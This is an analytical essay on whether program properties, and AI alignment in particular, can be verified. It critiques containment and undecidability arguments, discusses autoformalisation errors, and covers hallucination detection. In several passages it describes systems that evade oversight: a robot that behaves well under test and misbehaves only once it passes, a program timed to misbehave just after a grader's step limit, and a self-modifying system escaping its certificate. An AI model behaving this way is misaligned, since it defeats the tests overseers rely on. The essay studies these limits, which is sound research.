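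Pérez-Acle tried to measure how often ordinary programs are hard to judge. The main experiment used 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, with 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they performed a forbidden operation at some point. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had performed no forbidden operation by then.

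| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that it wrongly passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% of those with 24 instructions, none of those with 4 |
| 16 | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 | Two programs in the whole experiment |
| 128 or more | None |

Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs with one to four instructions, two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program in this set performed its first forbidden operation by step 6, so an 8-step test classified every program correctly.

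These error rates exclude programs whose true status Pérez-Acle's methods couldn't determine. This was unavoidable, because counting errors requires knowing the right answers. But any really hard programs would be among those excluded, so the results could make hard cases look rarer than they are.

Longer tests also don't help with every question. One rule required a program to publish the same values whichever of two secrets it received. At every length, the test wrongly failed some programs that obeyed this rule, though never more than 0.37% of them. At 1,024 and 4,096 steps, all the wrongly failed programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

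In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013), Hamkins and Miasnikov study Turing machines whose tape has a left end. If a machine tries to move left from the first cell, its head falls off the tape and the computation ends without officially halting. They prove that a fast program can decide halting for a share of these machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

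A random machine with many states usually goes through a long series of new states before it repeats one. Each new state is equally likely to send the head left or right, so until a state repeats, the head moves like a random walk. A random walk that starts at the end of a tape eventually steps off it with probability 1. In almost every machine, the head therefore falls off the tape before a state repeats, and a program can detect this by running a machine with *n* states for at most *n* steps.

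The proof doesn't work if the tape is infinite in both directions, because the head then has no end to fall off. For machines with such tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that halting is easy to decide for a fixed share, about 13.5%, which have no instruction that leads to the halting state. They leave open whether the stronger result holds.

A claim about "almost all programs" can depend on unimportant details, such as what counts as a program. If we count every text as a C++ program, including texts with errors that prevent them from running, almost all C++ programs do nothing. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set of numbers almost decidable if a program can decide membership in it for every number in some decidable set that contains almost all numbers. But we can make the hard cases as rare as we like by adding easy cases between them, without making any hard case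 easier.

People who write a program for a purpose usually have a reason to expect it to work, and a tool can sometimes find that reason. For example, a termination prover looks for a whole number that gets smaller at every step of the program but never falls below zero. If there is one, the program must stop. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the pair (*a*, *b*) with *b* and the remainder of *a* divided by *b*. The remainder is always smaller than *b*, so the second number shrinks at every step until it reaches 0 and the method stops. If the prover can't find such a number, it gives no answer.

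Jiang and colleagues had similar success with C-RASP programs, even though the general problem is undecidable. To check that one program accepts every text that another accepts, they use a verification tool to look for a text that the first rejects and the second accepts. But they tested only a small set of benchmarks, mostly from earlier papers, so their results don't give a success rate for software in general.

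We can't infer from these results how a grader will perform on programs that someone has selected because they pass. The 128-step test missed nothing among the random programs, but anyone who knows the limit can write a program that counts to 129 and then performs the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle's program that misbehaves only if Goldbach's conjecture is false passed even a million-step test.

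Selection can cause problems even if nobody intends to deceive the grader. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 candidate programs, of which 100 are right. The grader passes all 100 right programs and only 2% of the 9,900 wrong ones, which is 198 programs. It is correct on about 98% of the candidates, yet almost two-thirds of the programs it passed are wrong. If the developer submits one of the passing programs at random, it will probably be wrong.

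## The claim that AI alignment is undecidable, and the replies

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. An AI system is a program, and "never harms anyone" looks like a non-trivial property of its behaviour, so several papers have used the halting argument or Rice's theorem to claim that nobody can verify alignment. Most of their theorems are correct, but they concern programs that must decide the question for every system in a large class, whereas people usually want to know about one particular system.

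### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. It runs a program *R* on an input *D*, the state of the world. To contain it, a controller must block *R* if running it on *D* would harm humans, and allow it otherwise. The controller must therefore decide harm for every *R* and *D*. To prove that this is impossible, they use a program that works for any Turing machine *T* and input *I*:

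```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

The first step can't hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. The program therefore harms humans exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so a program that could decide whether any program harms humans could also solve the halting problem.

To extend the result from all programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that *R* can simulate every Turing machine and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. This assumption supports less than it seems to, because a system can simulate any Turing machine without letting the results trigger anything harmful, as a web browser runs strangers' scripts without letting them delete the user's files. If the system instead gives every program it receives access to the harmful operation, we don't need a decider to see that it is dangerous,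 because anyone could give it a program that does harm immediately.

They conclude that a controller will, at best, have a small but positive error rate. But all of its errors can be unnecessary refusals. A controller that blocks every doubtful program never lets harm through, although it doesn't meet their definition of containment, which requires allowing every harmless run.

The proof has to be different for robots, because a robot that must keep responding to its surroundings can't wait for *T* to stop. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, model a robot as a program that repeats a cycle of sensing and acting, with a fixed limit on the number of steps per cycle. A robot has a property such as "always obeys the traffic rules" if every endless sequence of situations and responses it can produce obeys them. They assume the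 robot has a general-purpose processor or can use one in the cloud.

In Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's proof, the robot simulates a few more steps of a machine *M* in each cycle. If a robot that stays idle forever has the property, they build one that idles until *M* stops and then copies a robot that breaks the rules. If an idle robot lacks the property, they build one that copies a good robot until *M* stops and then stays idle. In both cases the robot lacks the property exactly when *M* stops. The proof requires that a violation still counts if the robot idled first, and that no earlier activity can make up for idling forever. They say that "always acts ethically" meets these conditions.

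They also prove that no tester can always reach the right verdict by reading a robot's program and watching the robot for a finite time. Their robot behaves well during the test and misbehaves only if it passes. The proof holds even if the tester isn't a program, but it assumes that the robot learns the verdict and that a tester that fails a robot would fail it in every possible test.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", which are meant to stop a running robot from acting unethically. This conclusion is too strong, because a governor that vets each action before the robot performs it is a monitor and doesn't have to predict the robot's whole future. The theorems don't rule out such a governor if it can decide whether each single action is allowed.

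### A limit on testing

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that two separate barriers prevent any verifier of alignment from being sound and complete while running in polynomial time. Agarwal counts a system as aligned if its score for behaviour over all possible inputs reaches a threshold.

The semantic barrier comes from the known results that verification is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable for systems that can run any program. Agarwal notes that only the NP-hardness result applies to deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision.

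The statistical barrier is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one give the same output on every one. The paper's example is a classifier that takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but a test can distinguish them only if it uses an input between 0.04 and 0.06.

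A verifier that can read θ needs only one comparison, so the proof covers only verifiers that see nothing but outputs. Agarwal's definition, however, gives the verifier the system itself. Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. But in that case a fast, exact method would exist for the network problems behind the NP-hardness result, and it would work by reading the weights. The statistical barrier does limit customers who can only send inputs to a model and see its answers, but it doesn't limit verification in general.

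Agarwal's experiment has a similar problem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then tried to certify this with interval analysis. The method succeeded on a smaller box covering 49% of the square and failed on one covering 64%. But the hidden units divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so an exact check would be quick. The experiment shows how imprecise interval analysis can be, but it is little evidence of what other fast methods could certify.

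### Systems that rewrite themselves

A verified system may later change its own code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns each program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). The property in question is whether *x* and Φ(*x*) are either both safe or both unsafe.

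The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. It assumes that programs with the same behaviour have next versions with the same behaviour, which makes the property semantic. It also assumes that Φ makes some safe program unsafe, while the program that never answers is unsafe before and after the change. The property is then non-trivial, so no program can decide it for every *x*.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that the question remains undecidable even when we know that the present version is safe. This doesn't follow. In the paper's example, "safe" means "stops on every input", and the next version runs forever on every input except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so if we know that the present version is safe, we also know that the change will make it unsafe.

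The inference does hold for some other rules. Under one such rule, the next version searches the old version's outputs for a 1 before it answers anything. The old version might output 1 on input *n* if *M* has stopped within *n* steps, and 0 otherwise. It then stops on every input, so it is safe, but its next version stops only if *M* does.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. But a system could adopt a new version only after a trusted checker has accepted a proof that the new version is safe. If the first version is safe, every later version is too, however often the behaviour changes. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem does not apply if the permitted changes are restricted, though this limits self-improvement to some extent.

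The paper also argues that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must be a general AI too, and so needs its own supervisor. This argument leaves out certificates, which a small checker can verify even if a much larger program found them.

### Arbitrary programs and the ones we build

The main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas developers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Commenters on a forum post, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code*, made the same reply. One mentioned languages such as Idris and Coq, whose type systems can guarantee that accepted programs stop. *On Controllability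 of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI can't be contained, also notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. But some programs written in general-purpose languages, such as sorting programs in Python, aren't hard to verify. CSER adds that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, and we don't call them unpredictable in principle.

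Fox (2024) objects on different grounds in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finding that Rice's theorem can't in general be used to settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. Deciding such traits therefore isn't necessarily impossible. One reason for caution in applying the theorem to harm is that it covers only properties of the function a program computes, and harm also depends on what the program is connected to. The output "open the valve" may be harmless in one factory and deadly in another.

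CSER is right about the theorem, but "the ones we build" covers very different cases. An engineer can write a small program with its proof in mind. The developers of a neural network choose its structure and training data, but training sets the weights, so nobody writes the resulting program line by line. CSER grants that complex AI systems may be hard to predict in practice. The reply is also weaker for a company that offers to grade any program its customers submit, because the company doesn't choose the programs.

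### One system in an open-ended world

Choosing the system doesn't limit the situations it will meet. A commenter on *radical intuitionistic rundumschlag*, a forum post about logic, asked how anyone could prove that a single AI is aligned across all possible states of the world. This is a different problem from the one that Rice's theorem settles, as we can see by asking what varies from case to case:

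| Question | What varies | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given program safe on every input? | The program | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Is this one program safe on every input? | Nothing | Yes, trivially, but we need a proof to know the answer |
| Is this one program safe on a given input? | The input | Not for some programs, such as one that runs whatever program it receives |

The commenter's question is in the second row. A single case is never undecidable, and an unlimited number of inputs doesn't make a proof impossible. For example, a proof that a sorting program is correct covers every list. But the proof relies on an exact specification and on the program receiving only lists. A similar proof for an AI acting in the world would need an exact statement of which actions are acceptable and a model of what those actions cause. If that model is wrong, the proof may not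 apply to the real system.

The third row applies to claims that powerful AI must be unpredictable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, for example, uses results by Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably. If a system can run any program, no method can predict its behaviour on every input. But the system may still be easy to predict on almost every input it actually receives.

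The forum post also distinguishes between requiring that every situation have some right action and requiring that one policy pick a right action in every situation. In the halting problem, for example, every program has a right answer, either "it stops" or "it runs forever", but no AI can give the right answer for every program. No system can meet a specification that requires this, but a system can easily meet one that also accepts "don't know".

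Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, interprets these results more narrowly, as general worst-case results. They make a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions unlikely, but they don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. This interpretation fits the mathematics better than the claim that alignment is impossible to verify.

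Großmann also worries that any guarantee depends on its specification and its model of the world. Suppose an AI helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same help could become dangerous. Nobody could have discovered this by analysing the AI's code, however powerful their methods.

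### What proven parts preserve

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that if we can't verify every system after it is built, we could build only systems that we can verify. A revised version appeared in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

The argument starts from a judge, a program *J* that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if *J* accepts its output on every input. The proof that no verifier can decide this for every model uses a version of `contrary`, which runs the verifier on its own code and then produces output that makes the verdict wrong.

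They then propose starting from a finite set of models that people have proved aligned and combining them only by operations that preserve alignment. Every system built this way is aligned, and there can be infinitely many such systems. The reasoning is valid, but its usefulness depends on which operations preserve alignment.

Running one program on another's output preserves some properties. If both programs always stop, so does the combination. If the last program always outputs a number between 0 and 1, the combination does too. But *J* compares the final output with the original input, so it may reject a combination of programs that it accepts individually. For example, if *J* checks for doubling, it accepts two programs that each double a number but rejects their combination, which multiplies the number by four.

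Großmann similarly writes of groups of AI systems that "alignment does not compose". In one experiment Großmann cites, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that such experiments don't show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that works like the `checked` program from the previous section, except that when *J* rejects an output, the filter returns a fallback that *J* accepts, whereas `checked` returns "no answer". It works for any model that always stops, provided that *J* always stops and an acceptable fallback is available for every input. They assume that *J* already exists, and recognise that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. If the outputs are programs, *J* may have to decide what those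 programs will do, which can be undecidable.

AI agents run a model in a loop, which creates two more problems. The loop may never end, and because *J* judges only one output at a time, it could accept each of a thousand steps that together lead to an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. They claim that this makes alignment and other properties decidable, but add that it doesn't make a system aligned.

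The claim is true if inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, because a verifier can then try all 2ᴸ of them, though this usually takes too long to be practical. If inputs can have any length, the claim is false, as the earlier example of the always-stopping program *Q* shows.

A step counter can guarantee that a system stops. Melo and colleagues also suggest a utility function, *U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), in which the cost *C* of running for time *t* eventually exceeds any reward *R* for reaching a state *s*. They write that this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system pursues *U*, and whether a system pursues the objective its designers gave it is the question they set out to answer.

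### Agents that read each other's source code

The theorem also seems to limit what AI agents can learn about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program might cooperate only if it can tell that the other will cooperate too. The forum post on Rice's theorem argues that no agent can reliably work out such things about an arbitrary agent, or even about itself.

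One way around this is to compare source code. A program called IsMeBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two copies cooperate. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. Running the opponent to see what it does can also fail, because two programs that each begin by running the other never finish.

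Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proofs instead. Their approach leads to a program called FairBot:

```
fairbot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent(fairbot) = "cooperate"
    if the search finds one:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is less obvious that two FairBots cooperate, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The proof uses Löb's theorem: if a suitable system of axioms proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it also proves *S*. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument, with *S* as the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

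1. If *S* has a proof, FairBot's search finds it and FairBot cooperates, so *S* is true.
2. The axioms can prove step 1 from FairBot's definition.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove *S*.
4. Both FairBots find a proof of *S*, and both cooperate.

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because FairBot doesn't decide for every opponent whether that opponent will cooperate. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects if it doesn't find one.

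A real program has to limit its search, because an unlimited search that finds nothing never ends, and FairBot would never reach the point of defecting. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so FairBots with large enough limits can still cooperate. But a FairBot with a limit will defect against a willing opponent if the shortest proof of the opponent's cooperation exceeds that limit. An agent that wants others to cooperate with it therefore has a reason to make its own code easy to prove things about.

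## From what a program does to what its output means

FairBot only has to find out whether its opponent will cooperate, which is a question about what a program does. People who buy a grader for AI output usually have questions about meaning, such as whether a summary is accurate, an answer is relevant, or a reply is what the customer wanted. Rice's theorem covers only questions about what programs do, although people call both kinds "semantic". Graders of meaning also have limits, several of which have nothing to do with halting.

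### Two senses of "semantic"

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, which programs with the same input-output behaviour either all have or all lack. "Prints a true sentence" is not semantic, so the theorem does not apply to it. If a computer in Oslo and another in Lima run identical programs that print "It is raining here", one sentence may be true and the other false, because their truth also depends on where the programs run.

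We can make the property well defined by fixing the place and time, for example by asking whether a program prints a sentence that is true in Oslo at noon today. Rice's theorem then applies, but only because no general method can determine what a program will print, or whether it will print anything. Once the program has printed a sentence, that difficulty is gone. If the sentence is "It is raining," the grader only needs to know the weather in Oslo at noon.

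The buyer's sense of "semantic" also covers several things. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes hallucinations as fluent, persuasive outputs that are factually incorrect, unfaithful to the input or logically inconsistent. A grader can look for contradictions in the text alone, but it needs the original document to judge whether a summary is faithful, and facts about the world to judge whether it is factually correct. If a newspaper article gives the wrong date for a battle, a faithful summary repeats the mistake. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this distinction between faithfulness and factual correctness an established one.

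### What a grader needs to judge a finished output

If the specification is decidable, as it is for a sorted list or a completed sudoku, a grader can judge every finished output. Sentences of arithmetic are harder to judge. A grader can check "17 × 3 = 51" by calculating, but sentences may also contain "for every number" and "there is a number". For any program *M* and input *w*, we can use an encoding method that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931 to write a sentence about adding and multiplying whole numbers that is true exactly when *M* stops on *w*. A grader that correctly marked every sentence of arithmetic as true or false would therefore decide halting.

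In 1936, Alonzo Church proved a related result about first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". No program can decide, for all premises and conclusions in this logic, whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If the conclusion does follow, a program can confirm this by searching for a proof. Similarly, a program can eventually find any contradiction in a text written in first-order logic, but it can't always confirm that there is none.

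Truth in arithmetic is harder still, as Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s. Every sentence of arithmetic can be given a number. Suppose that some formula True(*n*), written in the language of arithmetic, holds exactly when *n* is the number of a true sentence. We could then write a sentence *L* that amounts to "True(*k*) does not hold", where *k* is the number of *L* itself. If *L* is true, then True(*k*) doesn't hold, so *L* isn't true. If *L* is false, then True(*k*) holds, so *L* is true. Both cases are impossible, so no such formula exists.

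Formulas of arithmetic can express the questions at every level of the hierarchy of undecidable questions. Arithmetical truth therefore lies above all the levels, and none of the halting oracles in that series could decide it. No program can confirm every true sentence of arithmetic either. If one could, it could also refute every false sentence by confirming its negation, and arithmetical truth would be decidable.

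These results concern all sentences of arithmetic, but a narrower language may be easy to grade. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide every sentence about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. For the full language, a sound grader can pass sentences that come with a certificate, such as a Lean proof, and abstain on the rest.

When the finished output is itself a program and the customer cares about what it will do, Rice's theorem applies again. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) use this kind of argument to show that filters on language model output have limits in principle.

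Factual claims raise a different problem. Suppose a language model writes "There are twelve chairs in the next room", and the grader has only this sentence and its own stored data. The room could contain twelve chairs or eleven, and the sentence and the grader would be the same in both cases. A grader that makes no random choices would give the same verdict in both, so it would be wrong in one of them unless it abstained. More computing power wouldn't help, because even a machine with a halting oracle can't count chairs it has no information about.

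The grader could use a camera, a database or a report from someone who has looked. But if the database is out of date, the grader may mark a true sentence wrong. It checks the sentence against the database, which is the same as checking the facts only if the database is right.

A grader may also lack the information it needs to tell whether a text is what someone wanted. Two customers may send the same request for a wedding speech, one hoping for jokes and the other for something solemn. A grader that sees only the request and the speech can't always judge correctly for both.

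### The gap between a specification and an intention

A proof can show that a program meets its specification on infinitely many inputs, but not that the specification is what people wanted. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued this in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). His opening example is a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon.

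Smith argues that programmers always work with a model that leaves out parts of the world. A proof can show that a program fits the model, but not that the model fits the world. If a model of the sky contains missiles but no moon, a program that reports the moon as missiles may still meet its specification.

The philosopher James Fetzer pointed to another gap in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof treats a program as a mathematical object, but the program's users depend on a physical machine, which can overheat or have a faulty chip. Fetzer concluded that people can establish what a machine will do only by observing it, and never with the certainty of a proof. Engineers can narrow this gap by also proving properties of the compiler and the chip's design, but these proofs don't show that a particular chip matches its design.

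We can't prove that a specification captures an intention, because the proof would need an exact statement of the intention. That statement would be a second specification, and we would then have to ask whether it captures the intention.

This problem is practical as well as philosophical. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that errors in specifications can be as dangerous as errors in programs. Its example is seL4, a small operating system kernel formally proved correct, whose developers had to revise the specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended.

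People can still find mistakes in a specification by working out what it implies. For example, they may notice that a specification for sorting lets a program return the empty list every time. Programs can help by searching for counterexamples or for conditions that nothing can satisfy. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes checkers of both kinds, but finds that many defects can be detected only by someone who understands what a statement was supposed to mean.

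Software testers call a similar difficulty the test-oracle problem. A test oracle is any means of telling whether a test's output is right, and is unrelated to a halting oracle. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker discussed programs that have no practical test oracle, including programs that people write because they don't know the answer. For example, nobody has the right answers to compare with a program's predictions of the climate in 2100.

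Testers can instead check relations that right answers must satisfy. For example, the sine of *x* always equals the sine of π − *x*, so a program that gives different values for the two has an error, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value. But a program that always returns 0 also passes this test. Relations like this can expose wrong outputs, but they rarely show that an output is right.

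### How faithfully people and models translate mathematics

Translating intentions into specifications should be easier in mathematics than in most fields, since mathematicians already write precisely. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. Lean can check that a translation is well-formed, and it can check a proof of the translated statement. But *SemantEq* (2026) points out that Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original.

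Even people who know both languages make mistakes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, had experts examine the human-written formal statements in two collections that researchers use to test AI systems. They found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the statements in miniF2F, which contains school competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which contains undergraduate theorems. *Discover and Prove* (2026) describes three recurring faults in such collections:

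- The formal statement gives away the answer that the solver was meant to find.
- It asks for a proof of only part of the original claim.
- It adds assumptions that the original problem doesn't allow.

A system can receive a valid certificate for any of these statements without having solved the original problem.

In a more recent test, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had several AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They first checked whether each translation compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well-formed. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, then compared it with the original, and the translation counted as faithful if both scored it at least 9 out of 10. For the two newest systems, GPT-5.2 was the only judge. The last column shows how many of the rejected translations were judged to be real errors,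 by human reviewers for the agent and by two other language models for the other systems.

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but rejected | Real errors among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 29 | 3 |

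The agent could search Lean's library and revise its translation whenever Lean reported an error. This feedback greatly increased the number of translations that compiled, but almost half of the increase came from translations that the judges rejected. Lean's error messages helped the agent write valid statements, but these did not always mean the same thing as the statements in the textbook.

One textbook statement is that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The statement implicitly assumes that the matrices have inverses, but the agent's translation leaves this assumption out. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. The translation looks like a word-for-word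 match, and one of the two judges gave it 10 out of 10.

The newer models did much better, and most of their rejected translations were the judge's mistakes or came from faulty textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a formula. Suppose that a share *e* of a system's compiled translations are unfaithful, and that the judge wrongly rejects a share *f* of the faithful ones and wrongly accepts a share *m* of the unfaithful ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

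*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

If *f* and *m* are both 10%, the probability that a rejected output is actually wrong is 79% for a translator that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% for one that is wrong 1% of the time. The same judge's rejections are therefore less likely to be correct when the translator makes fewer errors.

The true error rates of the newer models may be higher than the table shows, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training, and Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers of its own rejected translations. Still, the improvement from about 20% to 83% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

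Human judgement is an imperfect standard too. Three reviewers independently assessed another system's translations, and each pair agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases. In one case, they disagreed about whether a translation had to state a property that Lean already guaranteed.

Lean can sometimes expose a mistranslation. If the original theorem is true and the translation is provably false, the translation must be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' automatic review flagged a translation that was false because it lacked the condition *a* ≤ *b*. Most of the human reviewers had accepted it. But proving a translation true doesn't show that it is correct, because it can still mean something different from the original.

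Another approach is to compare a translation with one that an expert has already approved, and look for proofs that each implies the other. Mutual implication alone is too weak a test, because any theorem implies any other: we can ignore the first and prove the second from the axioms. Zhang and colleagues therefore used BEq, a method that also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from. BEq confirmed 113 of 183 pairs of translations and was inconclusive on the other 70. A successful check shows that two formal statements match, but a person still has to decide that one of them matches the textbook.

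Sometimes the available material doesn't determine whether a translation is faithful. A theorem about "rings", for example, may be about commutative rings if an earlier chapter of the book said so. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tests whether graders notice this problem by withholding material they need for a verdict. It calls the resulting cases "undecidable", but here the word means only that information is missing. A grader should abstain until it receives that information.

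### Learning what is right from examples

Instead of writing a specification, people can give a grader examples of right answers and let it learn. Karbasi and colleagues (2025) studied when this is enough to detect hallucinations. They describe detection as a game:

1. The detector knows a list of sets of statements, *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on, which may be infinite. One of these sets, *K*, contains exactly the right statements, but the detector doesn't know which set it is.
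2. An adversary shows the detector the members of *K* one by one, in any order, and must eventually show every member.
3. The detector can ask whether a language model is able to produce any given statement. Write *G* for the set of all statements that the model can produce.
4. After each example, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that *G* contains something outside *K*.

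The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. It may also check whether any statement belongs to any set on the list. The game therefore excludes the difficulty of undecidable specifications, and success depends only on whether the examples provide enough information.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for exactly the lists for which language identification is possible. Language identification is a game that E. Mark Gold introduced in the 1960s. The learner sees the same examples but has to name the set *K*, and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on *K*.

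An identifier can be turned into a detector as follows. After *t* examples, the detector takes the identifier's current guess and checks the first *t* statements in a fixed list of all possible statements. If the model can produce any of these statements that are outside the guessed set, the detector answers "hallucinates". Once the identifier has settled on *K*, the detector can be wrong only until it reaches the first wrong statement that the model can produce.

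The proof in the other direction uses a detector to identify *K*. The identifier runs the detector on each set on the list, treating the set as the output of a language model. It then guesses the first set that contains all the examples so far and in which the detector finds no hallucinations. An example eventually rules out any set that lacks a member of *K*, and the detector eventually rules out any set that contains all of *K* and something more, so the guess settles on *K*.

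An identifier needs more than a check for conflicts, as the multiples of whole numbers show. Let *L*ᵢ be the set of multiples of *i*, and suppose *K* is the multiples of 6. Every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 1, 2 and 3, so no example will rule out those three sets. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, point out that the learner can still identify *K* by calculating the greatest common divisor of the examples. After 12 and 24 the divisor is 12, and once 18 appears it drops to 6 and stays there. Hallucinations are therefore detectable in this case too, by Karbasi and colleagues' theorem.

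Detection does fail for another list that Kleinberg and Wei discuss, in which *K* is either all the whole numbers from 1 up or all of them except one. Suppose that the model can produce every number, so that it hallucinates exactly when a number is missing from *K*. The adversary can defeat any detector:

1. Hold back the number 1 and show 2, 3, 4 and so on, until the detector answers "hallucinates". If it never does, it fails, because the examples are then exactly those for a *K* that lacks 1.
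2. Show 1, then hold back the next number that hasn't appeared and continue with the numbers after it, until the detector answers "hallucinates" again.
3. Repeat this forever.

Every number eventually appears, so *K* contains all of them and the model never hallucinates. Yet the detector answers "hallucinates" infinitely often. It fails because a statement missing from the examples may be wrong or may just not have appeared yet.

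Many other lists have this problem. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts Gold's result that identification fails for any list that includes every finite set and at least one infinite set. But if the list itself is finite, identification and detection always succeed.

Detection becomes possible if the detector also sees wrong statements labelled as wrong. In this version of the game, the adversary must eventually show every possible statement, labelled right or wrong. The detector answers "doesn't hallucinate" until it sees a statement labelled "wrong" that the model can produce, and answers "hallucinates" from then on. If 5 is the missing number, it will eventually appear labelled "wrong". This method works for every list of sets.

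The strategy in Karbasi and colleagues' proof has a small mistake. It also outputs "hallucinates" when the model can't produce every correct statement, even though their definition allows a model to leave some out. The detector described here avoids this problem by ignoring the correct examples.

The detector classifies a whole model as "hallucinates" if the model can produce even one wrong statement, so a customer can't use the result to tell whether the answer on the screen is right. The results also become correct only in the limit, and nobody can generally tell when this has happened. After a million labelled examples, "doesn't hallucinate" may still be wrong, because the first example that shows otherwise could be the next one.

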